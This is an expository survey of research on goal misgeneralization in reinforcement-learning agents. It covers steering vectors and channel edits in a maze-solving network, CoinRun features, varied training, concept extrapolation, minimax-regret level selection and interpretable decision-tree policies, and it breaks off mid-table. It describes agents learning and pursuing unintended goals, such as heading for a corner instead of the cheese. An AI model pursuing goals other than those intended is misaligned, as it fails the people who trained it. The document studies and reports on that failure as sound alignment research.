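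In *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a summary of the new results, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) edit the seven most effective channels and plot the score against the target's distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner. The score is about 0.9 for targets on the path and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. The unedited mouse also tends to follow this path, so part of the high score is due to where it was going anyway. Dividing by the unedited mouse's score corrects for this. The ratio reaches about 5 for targets near the path, then declines, but stays above 1 at every distance. The edits help on average at every distance, but they can't send the mouse wherever the researchers choose.

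Real cheese placed at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has ways of tracking the cheese beyond the eleven channels. This is plausible, and the CoinRun agent likewise avoided most buzzsaws after it lost its main buzzsaw feature. But the edits are crude imitations of cheese. A single cell at +5.5 is far outside the channel's usual range, and the later layers may respond less well to it than to the pattern real cheese produces. The comparison does not separate these two explanations.

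### Subtracting the cheese

The cheese vector is a steering vector that uses all 128 channels. The team computes it once for each maze, from two pictures that differ only in whether they contain the cheese:

cheese vector = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

Here A stands for the layer's activations, and the mouse is at its starting square in both pictures. At every later step, the researchers replace the activations with

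A′ = A + α × cheese vector,

where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it.

Suppose the layer had three activations, (0.6, 0.1, 1.0) with the cheese and (−0.2, 0.1, 0.7) without it. The cheese vector is then (0.8, 0, 0.3). While the mouse is at the start, subtracting this vector gives exactly the activations without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations might be (0.5, 0.4, 0.9), and subtraction gives (−0.3, 0.4, 0.6). If the activations without cheese would now be (−0.2, 0.4, 0.8), the result is close but not the same, so the edit might not work away from the start.

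The cheese vector worked in most of the 100 mazes the team tested. At the decision square, the median probability of the action leading toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse became much more likely to turn toward the top-right corner. The probability of other actions, such as standing still, hardly changed. When the team added random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector, the mouse moved incoherently, so the vector's effect is not just general damage to the network.

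Adding the vector had almost no effect. The team first thought that it represented a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. The mouse was already likely to reach the cheese in many mazes, but the probability could have risen in those where it usually went past the cheese.

Grietzer proposed instead that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it removes the signs of cheese there, whereas adding it strengthens signs that are already clear enough. If this is right, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with cheese in the same place. The team found that it did, even when the walls were different, and often when the cheese was up to two squares away. A vector from a maze with cheese in a different place generally had no effect. These results confirmed a prediction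 of the researchers' account, although the prediction was about an edited network.

Subtracting the vector does not always have the same effect as hiding the cheese. In two of the mazes shown, the mouse behaves as it does when the cheese is removed from the picture, but in a third it behaves differently.

One commenter thought subtraction should work at almost any layer where the network is still mostly interpreting the picture. Subtraction on the pixels themselves, for example, would erase the cheese. The commenter suggested that the network begins to plan its moves at the layer where the method stops working.

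The method also depends on the cheese staying in the same place in the picture, which it does because the network always sees the whole maze. In CoinRun the view follows the character, so a buzzsaw moves across the picture. Turner first put the chance that the method would match the CoinRun study's buzzsaw edit at 70 percent, lowered it to 40 percent when he realized that the saws move, and later raised it to 60 percent after further results.

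### Motive or belief

Mini and colleagues say the eleven channels represent one of the agent's goals. A commenter on the first write-up asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese when it could simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. The commenter thought the belief explanation was at least as likely, because moving the cheese should directly change where the agent believes it is.

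Abel and Ho (2026) help distinguish the two in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They argue that goals combine with knowledge about the world to guide behavior, so new knowledge can change what an agent does without changing its goal. Someone given the wrong address for a friend will go to the wrong house but still want to see the friend. Setting a cell of channel 55 to +5.5 resembles giving the mouse a wrong address.

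Most of the experiments fit this reading. When the edit or swap places the apparent cheese far from the top-right corner, the mouse often ignores it, as it often ignores real cheese there. The edit seems to change where the cheese appears to be but not how much the mouse is drawn to cheese in that place. The cheese vector works only for cheese near one location, whereas a change in motivation should affect how the mouse responds to cheese anywhere. The network's structure also means that, in a large maze, the cell that marks the cheese can't yet reflect the position of a distant mouse, so it can't contain the final decision about whether to go to the cheese.

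Grietzer replied that the channels seem to start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The different effects of editing channels 42 and 88 give this some support. But the channels could provide only the cheese's position, and the later layers that use them could apply the conditions.

Turner answered that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location would therefore count as changing part of that motivation.

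The commenter agreed that motivation reduces to simple operations but doubted that editing beliefs would give people reliable control over more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, it may be impossible to work out which false belief would make it do something like put red balls in a blue basket. The commenter thought some agents might have another part, closer to their values, that would allow such control. Turner agreed that this kind of retargeting would probably not be practical for much more capable systems. He was more interested in learning how training produces motivations.

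The objection seems right about channel 55 on its own, but the network may not keep belief and motive fully separate. In training, the cheese always brought a reward, so the network never had to distinguish "the cheese is here" from "this is a place to go."

Experiments on animals distinguish goals from habits by making a reward worthless or moving it. In Abel and Ho's example, researchers move the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it has a goal. The maze agent has no memory, so it could adapt only through further training. Researchers could stop rewarding the cheese, retrain the network briefly until the mouse no longer sought it, and then check channel 55. If the channel still marked the cheese, it would be better described as representing the cheese's location than a motive to reach it. Mini and colleagues did not report such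 a test.

Knowing where the network locates the cheese isn't enough to predict which way the mouse will turn. A forecast would also need to account for how the later layers balance the cheese's influence against the corner's. In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues say they do not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

Locations and intended actions are more clearly separated in the channels of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found eight channels that mark the locations of objects, mostly the targets. Another 20 channels represent planned box movements. High activation on a square in one of these channels means that a box there will later move in a particular direction. By editing these 20 channels, the researchers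 made the agent take a different action of their choice in about 86 percent of cases.

The channels for planned movements also predicted what the unedited agent would do, sometimes more than ten steps ahead. This is closer to predicting behavior from internals than anything the cheese-tracking channels provide, although the researchers tested it on ordinary levels. Channel 55 is more like the Sokoban channels that mark objects than those that hold plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a related distinction to language models by assessing an agent's behavior against its internal beliefs as well as against the facts.

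## The pull toward the top-right corner

The cheese is a patch of yellow pixels, so researchers could delete it from a picture of the maze and see which activations changed. They can't do the same with the corner, because every maze has one and it looks like any other bend in a corridor. The tendency to go there is also hard to define. The mouse might be heading for a particular place in the picture, for the highest and rightmost square it can reach, or up and right wherever the walls allow. These rules produce the same route in many mazes, and in some the mouse stops well short of the corner.

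In January 2023, Turner tried to find steering vectors for something other than cheese and failed. Lisa Thiergart, who studied the mouse's corner-seeking separately, had also searched for a vector that would steer it to the corner. A colleague then objected that if subtracting activations was a general method, it should have produced more than one useful vector. Turner agreed and decided he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find a second one within a day.

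### A maze and its altered copy

The idea that worked came from watching the mouse. Peli Grietzer had noticed that it went to the top right more often when the highest, rightmost square it could reach was close to the actual corner of the picture. Turner therefore took a maze and made a copy with an extra corridor leading to that corner. He ran the network on both pictures, with the mouse at its starting square and the cheese in the same place, and calculated

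top-right vector = A(maze with the extra corridor) − A(original maze),

where A again stands for the activations halfway through the network, at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels. He then added this vector to the activations at every step as the mouse moved through the original maze. He had given the idea a 30 percent chance of working on the first attempt, and it did.

The order of the subtraction matters because adding and subtracting the vector have very different effects. Mini and colleagues reverse the order in their main text, but their appendix and Turner's write-up use the order given here. The corridor also has to connect to the rest of the maze. In Turner's experience, an isolated open square in the corner was not enough.

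In one maze, the mouse normally settled on the right-hand side, far below the corner, but with the vector added it went all the way up to the corner. Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes and found that the vector made the mouse more likely to turn toward the corner. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and in one of them there was none. Making the vector larger added little. In the maze that Turner tested most, half the vector had a small effect and the whole vector a strong one, but multiplying it by five or ten did not strengthen the pull further. At twenty times, the mouse tended to move down or left wherever it was.

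Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, which Turner could not explain. Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks how much priority the corner has and that the vector raises this priority, but then subtracting the vector should lower it. A reader of Turner's write-up proposed instead that the vector changes how the network perceives the maze, so that it responds as if a path led all the way to the corner. This fits the results better, because the original maze has no such path for subtraction to remove. Grietzer had given a similar explanation for why the cheese vector works only when subtracted.

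To see how this could happen, suppose an activation is 0 in the original maze and 0.8 in the copy with the corridor. Adding the vector raises it to 0.8, as if the corridor were there. Subtracting the vector lowers it to −0.8, but the next layers first replace negative numbers with zero, so they still work with 0. This can't be the whole explanation, because a shortcut also carries the negative number past those layers. A better test would be to subtract the vector in the copy that has the corridor, after the mouse has left its starting square. If the reader is right, the mouse should then behave as it does in the original maze.

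### From one maze to another

A vector from one maze often works in another, which surprised Turner because he had expected any pull toward the corner to be mixed with information about the walls. *And the top-right vector also transfers across mazes?*, a comment on his write-up, offers a possible reason. The vector might change how much weight the network gives to rules it already has, such as "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner," rather than encode a route or a place. The commenter suggested building a small network by hand, with two such rules and a third part that weighs them, to see whether it could behave the same way.

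The failures fit this idea less well. In one maze, a vector taken from another maze made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. In another, a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a much larger one. Small mazes are centered in the picture with padding around them, so the top-right corner of a small maze lies near the middle of a large one. A vector that encoded a location in the picture could well have this effect. If the vector only gave more weight to an existing rule about the corner, the mouse should have gone to the top-right corner of the large maze.

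Mini and colleagues also added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time. In the maze they show, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as if each edit had worked separately. They had thought the two changes might interfere, and they claim only that sometimes they don't.

The top-right vector makes the agent's known mistake more common. But it changes all 128 channels of its layer, so it gives little indication of which parts of the network send the mouse to the corner in an ordinary shifted maze. A study published later in 2023 looked for these parts much closer to the output.

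### One wall and channel 121

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* was a final project for ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers. It investigated why the same mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, starting with two mazes that differed in the position of one wall. The path from the mouse to the cheese led up in the first maze and right in the second. Any part of the network that had the same activations for both mazes could not encode which way to go.

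The largest difference was in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer. Only two fully connected layers follow, and they turn that layer's activations into action probabilities. Adding up the channel's activations, which are never negative at this point, for the two mazes and their rotated versions gave eight sums. Two were high, at 36.7 and 35.3, and the other six were between 1.4 and 10.4. The sum was high when the path to the cheese led up. Adding up the whole grid discards its layout, but the only pattern found in that layout was high values around the mouse.

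Results from eight versions of one maze could easily be misleading, so the author next measured the channel in 2,000 random mazes of the largest size, with the mouse on a random square from which it could move up. Half had the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 block, as in training, and half had it elsewhere. In both groups, high sums went with an upward path to the cheese, but much more reliably when the cheese was in the top-right block. In those mazes, a sum above 30 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up, which was not true of the mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

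The main comparison used only mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and the sum was above 30, with 1,000 mazes in each group. The author recorded where the upward path led and whether up was the mouse's most likely move:

| Upward path and most likely move | Cheese placed as in training | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to the cheese, mouse goes up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Leads to the cheese, mouse goes another way | 0% | 4.4% |
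| Leads to the corner, mouse goes up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Leads to the corner, mouse goes another way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

When the cheese is placed as in training, a high sum almost perfectly predicts that up leads to the cheese. In the shifted mazes, up led to the cheese in only 39.1 percent of cases and to the corner in 60.9 percent, yet the mouse still went up in 95.1 percent of these cases. The author's interpretation is that the last two layers turn a high sum into a move up both in training, where that move nearly always leads to the cheese, and in the shifted mazes, where it often leads to the corner.

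In both groups, the sum was high only when up led to the cheese or the corner, so the channel does not simply reflect a preference for going up. The mouse followed the channel more often when it pointed to the corner, going up in 99 percent of the shifted mazes where up led to the corner and 89 percent of those where up led to the cheese. Something else in the network must sometimes outweigh channel 121, and in these mazes it did so mostly when up led to the cheese.

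The author warns that the contrast between the two groups is probably exaggerated, because decision squares tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training block. But a separate plot supports the general pattern, showing that channel 121 indicated the path to the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the corner. The behavioral statistics show the same trend in the mouse's choices.

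These results also show that studying a network only under training conditions can lead to a wrong forecast. Even when the cheese is in the training block, the mouse sometimes has to choose between it and the corner, and in those mazes channel 121 almost always followed the cheese. A researcher who had examined the channel only under training conditions could reasonably have concluded that it detected the direction to the cheese and forecast that the mouse would find cheese anywhere. The channel's link to the corner became visible only in shifted mazes, where people already knew that the mouse went wrong.

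### Silencing the channel

A channel can accompany an action without causing it, so the author tested channel 121 by setting it to zero for every picture. If the channel helps cause the mouse to go up, this should make the mouse less inclined to do so. That would normally hurt its performance, so the author chose mazes where it should help, with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner.

The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it should seldom need to go up to reach cheese at the bottom right, and the channel should rarely be useful. But in shifted mazes the channel often has a high sum when up leads to the top-right corner, and the mouse usually goes up. The author concluded that the channel probably did more harm than good in these mazes and that the mouse should find the cheese more often without it.

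The author ran the original and the edited agent in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares. In the largest mazes, the mouse so rarely reaches cheese in that position that there would have been few successes to compare. The results were:

| | Original agent succeeded | Original agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Edited agent succeeded | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited agent failed | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The original agent solved 40.1 percent of the mazes and the edited agent solved 52.3 percent, including 36.6 percent that both solved. The edited agent solved 157 mazes (15.7 percent) that the original had failed, and failed 35 (3.5 percent) that the original had solved. Chance differences between two runs would fall about equally in both directions, so chance is very unlikely to explain a split this uneven.

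The four shares add up to only 98 percent, and the author does not explain what happened in the remaining 20 or so mazes. Those mazes can't account for the result, because even if the edit had turned a success into a failure in every one of them, it would have done so in only 55 mazes overall, while turning a failure into a success in 157.

Among the CoinRun and maze studies, this is the clearest case of someone using a finding inside the network to predict an improvement and then achieving it. The author inferred from what a channel does that it should cause a particular harm on shifted levels, then removed the channel, and the agent did better on those levels. Removing the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent also confirmed a prediction, but it made the agent die more often, on levels of the familiar kind. The cheese vector and the top-right vector both draw the mouse away from its reward.

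This still falls short of forecasting the failure from the agent's internals, because the prediction was about an edited agent rather than the original, and the failure was already known. The prediction gave the direction of the change but not its size, and the edited mouse still missed the cheese in almost half the mazes.

The choice of mazes is a more serious limitation. With the cheese at the bottom right, almost any change that discourages upward moves might help. Someone who had only watched the mouse could have proposed one, such as halving the probability of moving up at every step. If the mouse had a 60 percent chance of going up and a 40 percent chance of going right, halving the first number and rescaling would raise the chance of going right to 57 percent. The author did not compare the edit with a correction this crude. If the crude correction worked equally well, knowing about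 channel 121 would have added an explanation but no practical benefit.

The author also did not report how the edited agent did when the cheese was in other places. In training mazes the cheese is near the top right and the mouse has to go up many times to reach it, so silencing the channel could well hurt performance there more than it helped in the chosen mazes. The edit can't be called a repair until someone measures that. A person who already knows that the cheese is at the bottom right could use the edit, but the agent is supposed to find the cheese without such help.

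### Many small pushes

Channel 73 does the same as channel 121, but for moves to the right, and so closely that the author checked the code for mistakes three times. When its sum was above 30 in shifted mazes, the mouse went right in 98 percent of cases, although the path to the cheese led right in only 33 percent. The author labeled others among the ten channels most affected by the original wall change "down," "left" or combinations such as "up or left," but tested only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

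Setting the 16 most important channels to zero at once changed the mouse's moves considerably in the original maze, but it still went to the cheese. The author admits that this test was poor. Channel 121 is often near zero anyway, so setting it to zero gives the last layers a familiar input. Another of the important channels normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so a zero there would never occur in play. Still, the result suggests that the network spreads information about direction over many channels.

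From these results, the author hypothesized that many components each push for a particular move, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the last layers add up the pushes, so the mouse goes wherever the total is larger. A reader recognized this as shard theory, and the author agreed that it fit. But a fully connected layer always computes weighted sums of its inputs, so this description would fit almost any network with such layers. The same channel can also push toward the cheese in one maze and toward the corner in another. This finding is less trivial, because separate sets of components for each goal would not behave that way.

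The hypothesis doesn't explain why the channels respond to the path to the corner. The author's "wild guess" is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, which is a fairly good rule when the cheese is always near it, and then gradually learned to go to the cheese. Training ended once the mouse succeeded every time, before the older habit had disappeared. Researchers could test this guess with copies of the network saved during training. If it is right, channel 121 or its forerunner should respond to the path to the corner in the early copies, even in mazes where the cheese lies another way.

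The maze generator may also help explain the neat division into directions. The author noticed that squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. From an open square with one odd and one even coordinate, the mouse can therefore move only up and down or only left and right. In less regular mazes, the network might not have formed a channel with such a simple meaning.

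### Looking for the corner with standard tools

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the maze agent with common inspection methods. They already knew of the corner bias from the behavioral tests by Langosco and colleagues and set out to see whether these methods would reveal it.

Trim and Grayston first displayed each channel as a picture, which they call a feature map. In the first layer, the maps lit up at walls, paths and corners. In the next block of layers, several marked the area around the mouse, but none singled out the cheese. They thought the network might ignore the cheese because training always put it in a similar place, in which case the lack of a cheese map would be a sign of goal misgeneralization. Their other explanation was that the network picks out the cheese only in deeper layers.

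The second explanation is much more plausible, since Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese slightly later in the network. Trim and Grayston's own later analysis also counts against the first explanation. When they grouped the cells of the first layer by their values across all channels, the cheese formed its own class. The information was therefore already in the first layer, but it wasn't visible in any single channel. The method gave no clear picture at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, because one automatic grouping put a large part of the image into a single class and every other cell into a class by itself.

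For the corner itself, they relied mainly on action probabilities. In a maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability of more than 80 percent. To check whether it simply preferred going up, they tried a maze where a step left brought it closer to its destination, and it went left with a probability of 96 percent. With the cheese at the bottom left, it moved right with a probability of 69 percent. These are behavioral tests, and each figure comes from a single maze.

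Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps. For the maze with cheese at the bottom left, the map highlighted the mouse and a broad area at the top right, but the cheese only faintly. This is consistent with a pull toward the corner, but they already expected one when they read the map. They describe the activation near the cheese in another map as high and, a few sentences later, as minimal, which shows how open such maps are to interpretation.

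They tested one idea drawn from the maps, that the mouse might use the corner as a stopping point on the way to the cheese. If so, it should head for the cheese once it reached the corner. They placed the mouse in the corner, with the path to the cheese leading left. The probability that it moved down was about 51 percent, and the probability that it moved left was less than 10 percent.

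## More varied training levels compared with editing the network

The researchers who found the coin and buzzsaw features in CoinRun also asked why the network had readable features at all. These features marked objects, whose arrangement CoinRun's generator changes, while the layers that dealt with the unchanging drawings and rules remained hard to read. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to form readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as drawings, objects or rules, if and only if its training is varied enough at that level.

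The reasoning behind the "only if" half is that when training levels vary little, an agent can score well by memorization, using features that work only on those levels. A person has no reason to find such features meaningful. The researchers hold the "if" half less strictly, because variety alone won't produce a feature for something that doesn't matter in the game.

If the hypothesis is right, how well people can interpret a network's features is related to how well the agent will do on new levels. An agent with many uninterpretable features might therefore generalize badly.

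### Readable features and unseen levels

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number, and ran every agent on 10,000 unseen levels. For eight features per agent, two of the researchers separately judged whether the feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

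| Training levels | Unseen levels finished | Features judged readable (average) | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent finished more than 99 percent of its own training levels. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly from start to finish, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. That agent's features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

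The ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher judged 52.5 percent of the features readable, while the other judged only 8.75 percent readable. The raters did not see how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which made them more likely to find one. The researchers call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

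The scoring rule probably adds to the correlation, because raters judge whether an attribution makes sense by comparing it with what should matter in the game. If an agent recognizes a memorized level by its background, the feature that responds to the background fails this test, even if a person can name what it responds to.

Unreadable features would have correctly warned of poor generalization in agents trained on few levels. The agents trained on 1,000 levels had nearly perfect training scores but few readable features, and they failed about a quarter of unseen levels. The warning is weaker in the middle of the range, where the 3,000-level agents finished 90 percent of unseen levels with only about a third of their features readable. Anyone who has the level generator can run the agent on new levels instead, which is quicker than rating features and far more precise. Feature ratings would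 be more useful where new levels are hard to obtain. The number of training levels is a poor substitute for either check, because different games need different amounts of variety. In OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, agents trained on 20,000 randomly generated mazes still did noticeably worse on unseen ones.

Neither measure helped predict the wrong goal, because the coin was at the far right of every level, both in training and in the unseen levels. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has only memorized its levels lacks the skill to pursue any goal in a new one.

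The hypothesis is consistent with this result because it concerns variety at a particular level of abstraction, and CoinRun never varied the coin's position relative to the end wall. Read strictly, the hypothesis implies that the network should have no readable feature for a coin apart from its usual surroundings. The later search on levels with the coin moved found no such feature, but nobody appears to have drawn this implication beforehand.

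### Moving a few coins during training

The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of training levels for each, and tested them all on levels with moved coins. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it to the end, and moving it in more levels helped further. The paper shows the rates only in a graph, from which one reader of the first version estimated that 2 percent had cut these failures to about a third.

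The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins rose. He guessed that they had started trying something harder than running to the right and were not yet good enough at it. If so, longer training might remove the problem, but the team did not report trying it.

Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could be instead of how often it moved. They trained one agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level. This agent went for coins anywhere in the level, including the left 80 percent, where it had never seen one during training. The agent trained with the coin fixed at the end scored almost the same on moved-coin levels whether or not the coin was visible. Random recordings on *CoinRun videos* show the agent with the more varied training collecting coins wherever they are while still dodging obstacles.

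The maze agent had similarly varied training but did worse. In the largest mazes, its 5 × 5 training block was also a fifth of the maze's width, yet the mouse missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose. The difference may come from what the agents see. The CoinRun picture follows the character, so a coin some way before the end wall can look the same as a coin near the start. The maze picture shows the whole maze, so cheese on the left appears in a part of the picture where it never appeared during training. The fully connected layers near the output have separate weights for each position, and PPO never trained those weights on cheese there. Neither team tested this explanation.

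Designers can sometimes add the right variety without guessing which wrong goal an agent will learn. In another game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, because it destroyed enough monsters during training to experience the game without them.

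In CoinRun, longer episodes would not have moved the coin, so someone had to suspect that its position mattered.

### Shifted levels without rewards

Retraining an agent on levels where the coin has been moved requires a reward for touching it. Armstrong and colleagues got an agent to pursue the coin without rewards from such levels, using a method they call concept extrapolation. The method starts from the fact that "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the training rewards equally well.

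Their agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, mostly by moving right, and stored pictures of the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave high scores for being at the right-hand end, the other for getting the coin. The algorithm is proprietary, so the paper only outlines how it works. It belongs to a family of methods that train several models to agree on the labeled examples while relying on different features, so that they disagree on new ones.

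The agent can then pursue the average of the two candidates, which Armstrong and colleagues call the prudent version. This agent got the coin in 65.42 percent of moved-coin levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. Alternatively, a person can look at one typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and choose the right candidate. After that single choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward, and got the coin in 71.70 percent. The extra training was a two-thousandth of the 200 million steps the standard agent had needed.

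The recordings support the idea that the retrained agent's goal had changed. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the end wall with the coin behind it, while the retrained agent turned back. In another, the standard agent stayed away from a group of monsters, while the retrained agent jumped straight to a coin near them. The retrained agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained on real rewards for moved coins, so their figures don't show how much of the possible improvement the method achieved.

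The two pictures also give a kind of warning, because a person can see from them, before the agent acts, that the training rewards fit two different goals. But they don't show which goal a particular network has learned. The method could produce the same two candidates for the hypothetical agents Coin and Right, which had the same training. It also needs some levels where the coin has moved, though nobody has to label them.

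### Searching for the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for a way to make good use of such levels when they are very rare. Their central quantity is regret:

regret on a level = best possible average score on that level − the agent's average score on it

Suppose touching the coin is worth 1, and 2 percent of training levels have the coin on a ledge that Right always runs past. Ignoring the time discount, Coin averages 1.00 and Right averages 0.98. Training rarely finds the best agent. If it can stop at any agent whose average is within 0.05 of the best, it may stop at Right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the tolerance (here 0.05), some agent that fully pursues the wrong goal counts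 as good enough. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, but in CoinRun a share of 2 percent was enough to prevent much of it.

Suppose a second program chooses the levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible. It would give Right only ledge levels, where the regret is 1, but it could find no level where Coin has any regret. So an agent whose worst regret is within 0.05 of the smallest achievable can't be Right. The proof extends this to every mix of the available levels, showing that such an agent always scores within that tolerance of the best possible score.

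Choosing levels by low scores would work less well than choosing them by high regret. If a wall seals off the coin, every agent scores zero, and the second program could choose that level forever without teaching the agent anything. The regret on that level is also zero, so a program that selects for high regret would not choose it.

The program keeps a list of the levels with the highest estimated regret, trains the agent on them, and checks newly generated levels for more to add. A more advanced version called ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels on its list. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in three grid games. In one game the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, a mouse needs keys to open chests, and an agent trained with few keys and many chests may later collect far more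 keys than it can use. The share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

Ordinary training led to the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless about 10 percent of levels separated the goals. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough. All the regret-based methods prevented this failure in the corner game when 1 percent of levels separated the goals. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the true best score for each level. It was then robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

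That calculation requires solving every level, which is feasible only in simple games. In other games, the program has to use the agent's highest score so far on the level. Suppose a mouse has never opened more than one of three chests. Its best and usual scores are then the same, so the estimated regret is zero and the program drops a level that the mouse badly needs to practice. In the key game, where agents seldom get high scores on such levels by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

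This method doesn't require anyone to name the wrong goal in advance, which is an advantage over moving the coin by hand. But the program can train the agent only on levels it can reach. If its generator always put the coin against the end wall, it would never find a ledge level. Even when the original set had no levels with the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL prevented the failure if its random changes could separate the two, but a designer had to allow those changes. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels. In effect, it tests the agent's behavior throughout training and trains the agent on the levels where it fails.

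### A policy that people can read directly

These methods change what the agent learns but don't make the agent easier to interpret. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) instead replace the policy network with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, a tree might check for lava on the square ahead, turn the agent if there is any, and otherwise go on to another question.

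Earlier methods often trained a network and then fitted a tree to its choices, so the tree that a person reads can behave differently from the agent that learned the task. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, where scores closer to zero are better, a network averaged −191 and a small tree fitted to a network averaged −1,251. The new method, SYMPOL, uses PPO to train the tree directly and averaged −323. Its value function is still a neural network, but it doesn't choose the actions.

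Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL in DistShift, a small grid game in which the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The agent solved it reliably. Its tree had rules for keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which in this level amounts to following the wall, and for not stepping into lava. It had no rules for getting around lava or finding the goal. When the researchers placed the goal and the lava randomly, the agent got stuck.

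This is closer to a forecast from an agent's internals than anything in the CoinRun and maze studies. The evidence came from the policy itself, it concerned the unaltered agent, and the test on shifted levels confirmed it. Marton and colleagues present their reading of the policy as coming before the test, but they did not record a prediction, and they chose a game designed to expose this kind of failure. They also report no success rate for the randomized levels.

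It is doubtful that the agent had a wrong goal, because getting stuck looks more like a loss of skill, which both definitions of goal misgeneralization exclude. The tree showed that the agent had no rule for the intended goal, so a person could infer that it would fail when the goal moved, but it is harder to work out where a skilled agent would go instead.

The researchers next retrained the agent with the goal and lava in random places. The new tree had rules for avoiding lava and walls and for recognizing the goal and stepping onto it, and the agent solved the randomized levels. Reading the first tree gave the researchers a reason to retrain, and reading the new one showed them what retraining had changed. Neither the CoinRun study nor the maze study compares readings of a policy before and after retraining in this way.

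Marton and colleagues warn that agents with unreadable policies fail in the same way, possibly unnoticed, and that finding the flaw in them would take external tools or complex test cases. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the case study and the warning about unnoticed failures. But the test that exposed the flaw only moved the goal and the lava, which is no more complex than moving a coin.

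The approach also depends on inputs that already have names, such as "lava ahead". A CoinRun picture consists of 12,288 color values, and a tree that tested them one at a time would be very hard to read. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average and matched networks in several grid games, but in a spacecraft-landing task the tree's average score was −57, compared with 241 for a network.

### What each repair needs

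Silencing channel 121 in the maze agent improved results on shifted levels, which is the best evidence for editing the network. The table compares this edit with the changes to training.

| Method | What people must know or supply | Best reported result | Harm or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving coins in training | That position may matter; rewarded levels with moved coins | Large improvement from 2% of levels | Apparently more deaths and stuck episodes |
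| Concept extrapolation | 50 shifted levels without rewards; one human choice | Coin reached in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1% | No results given for ordinary levels |
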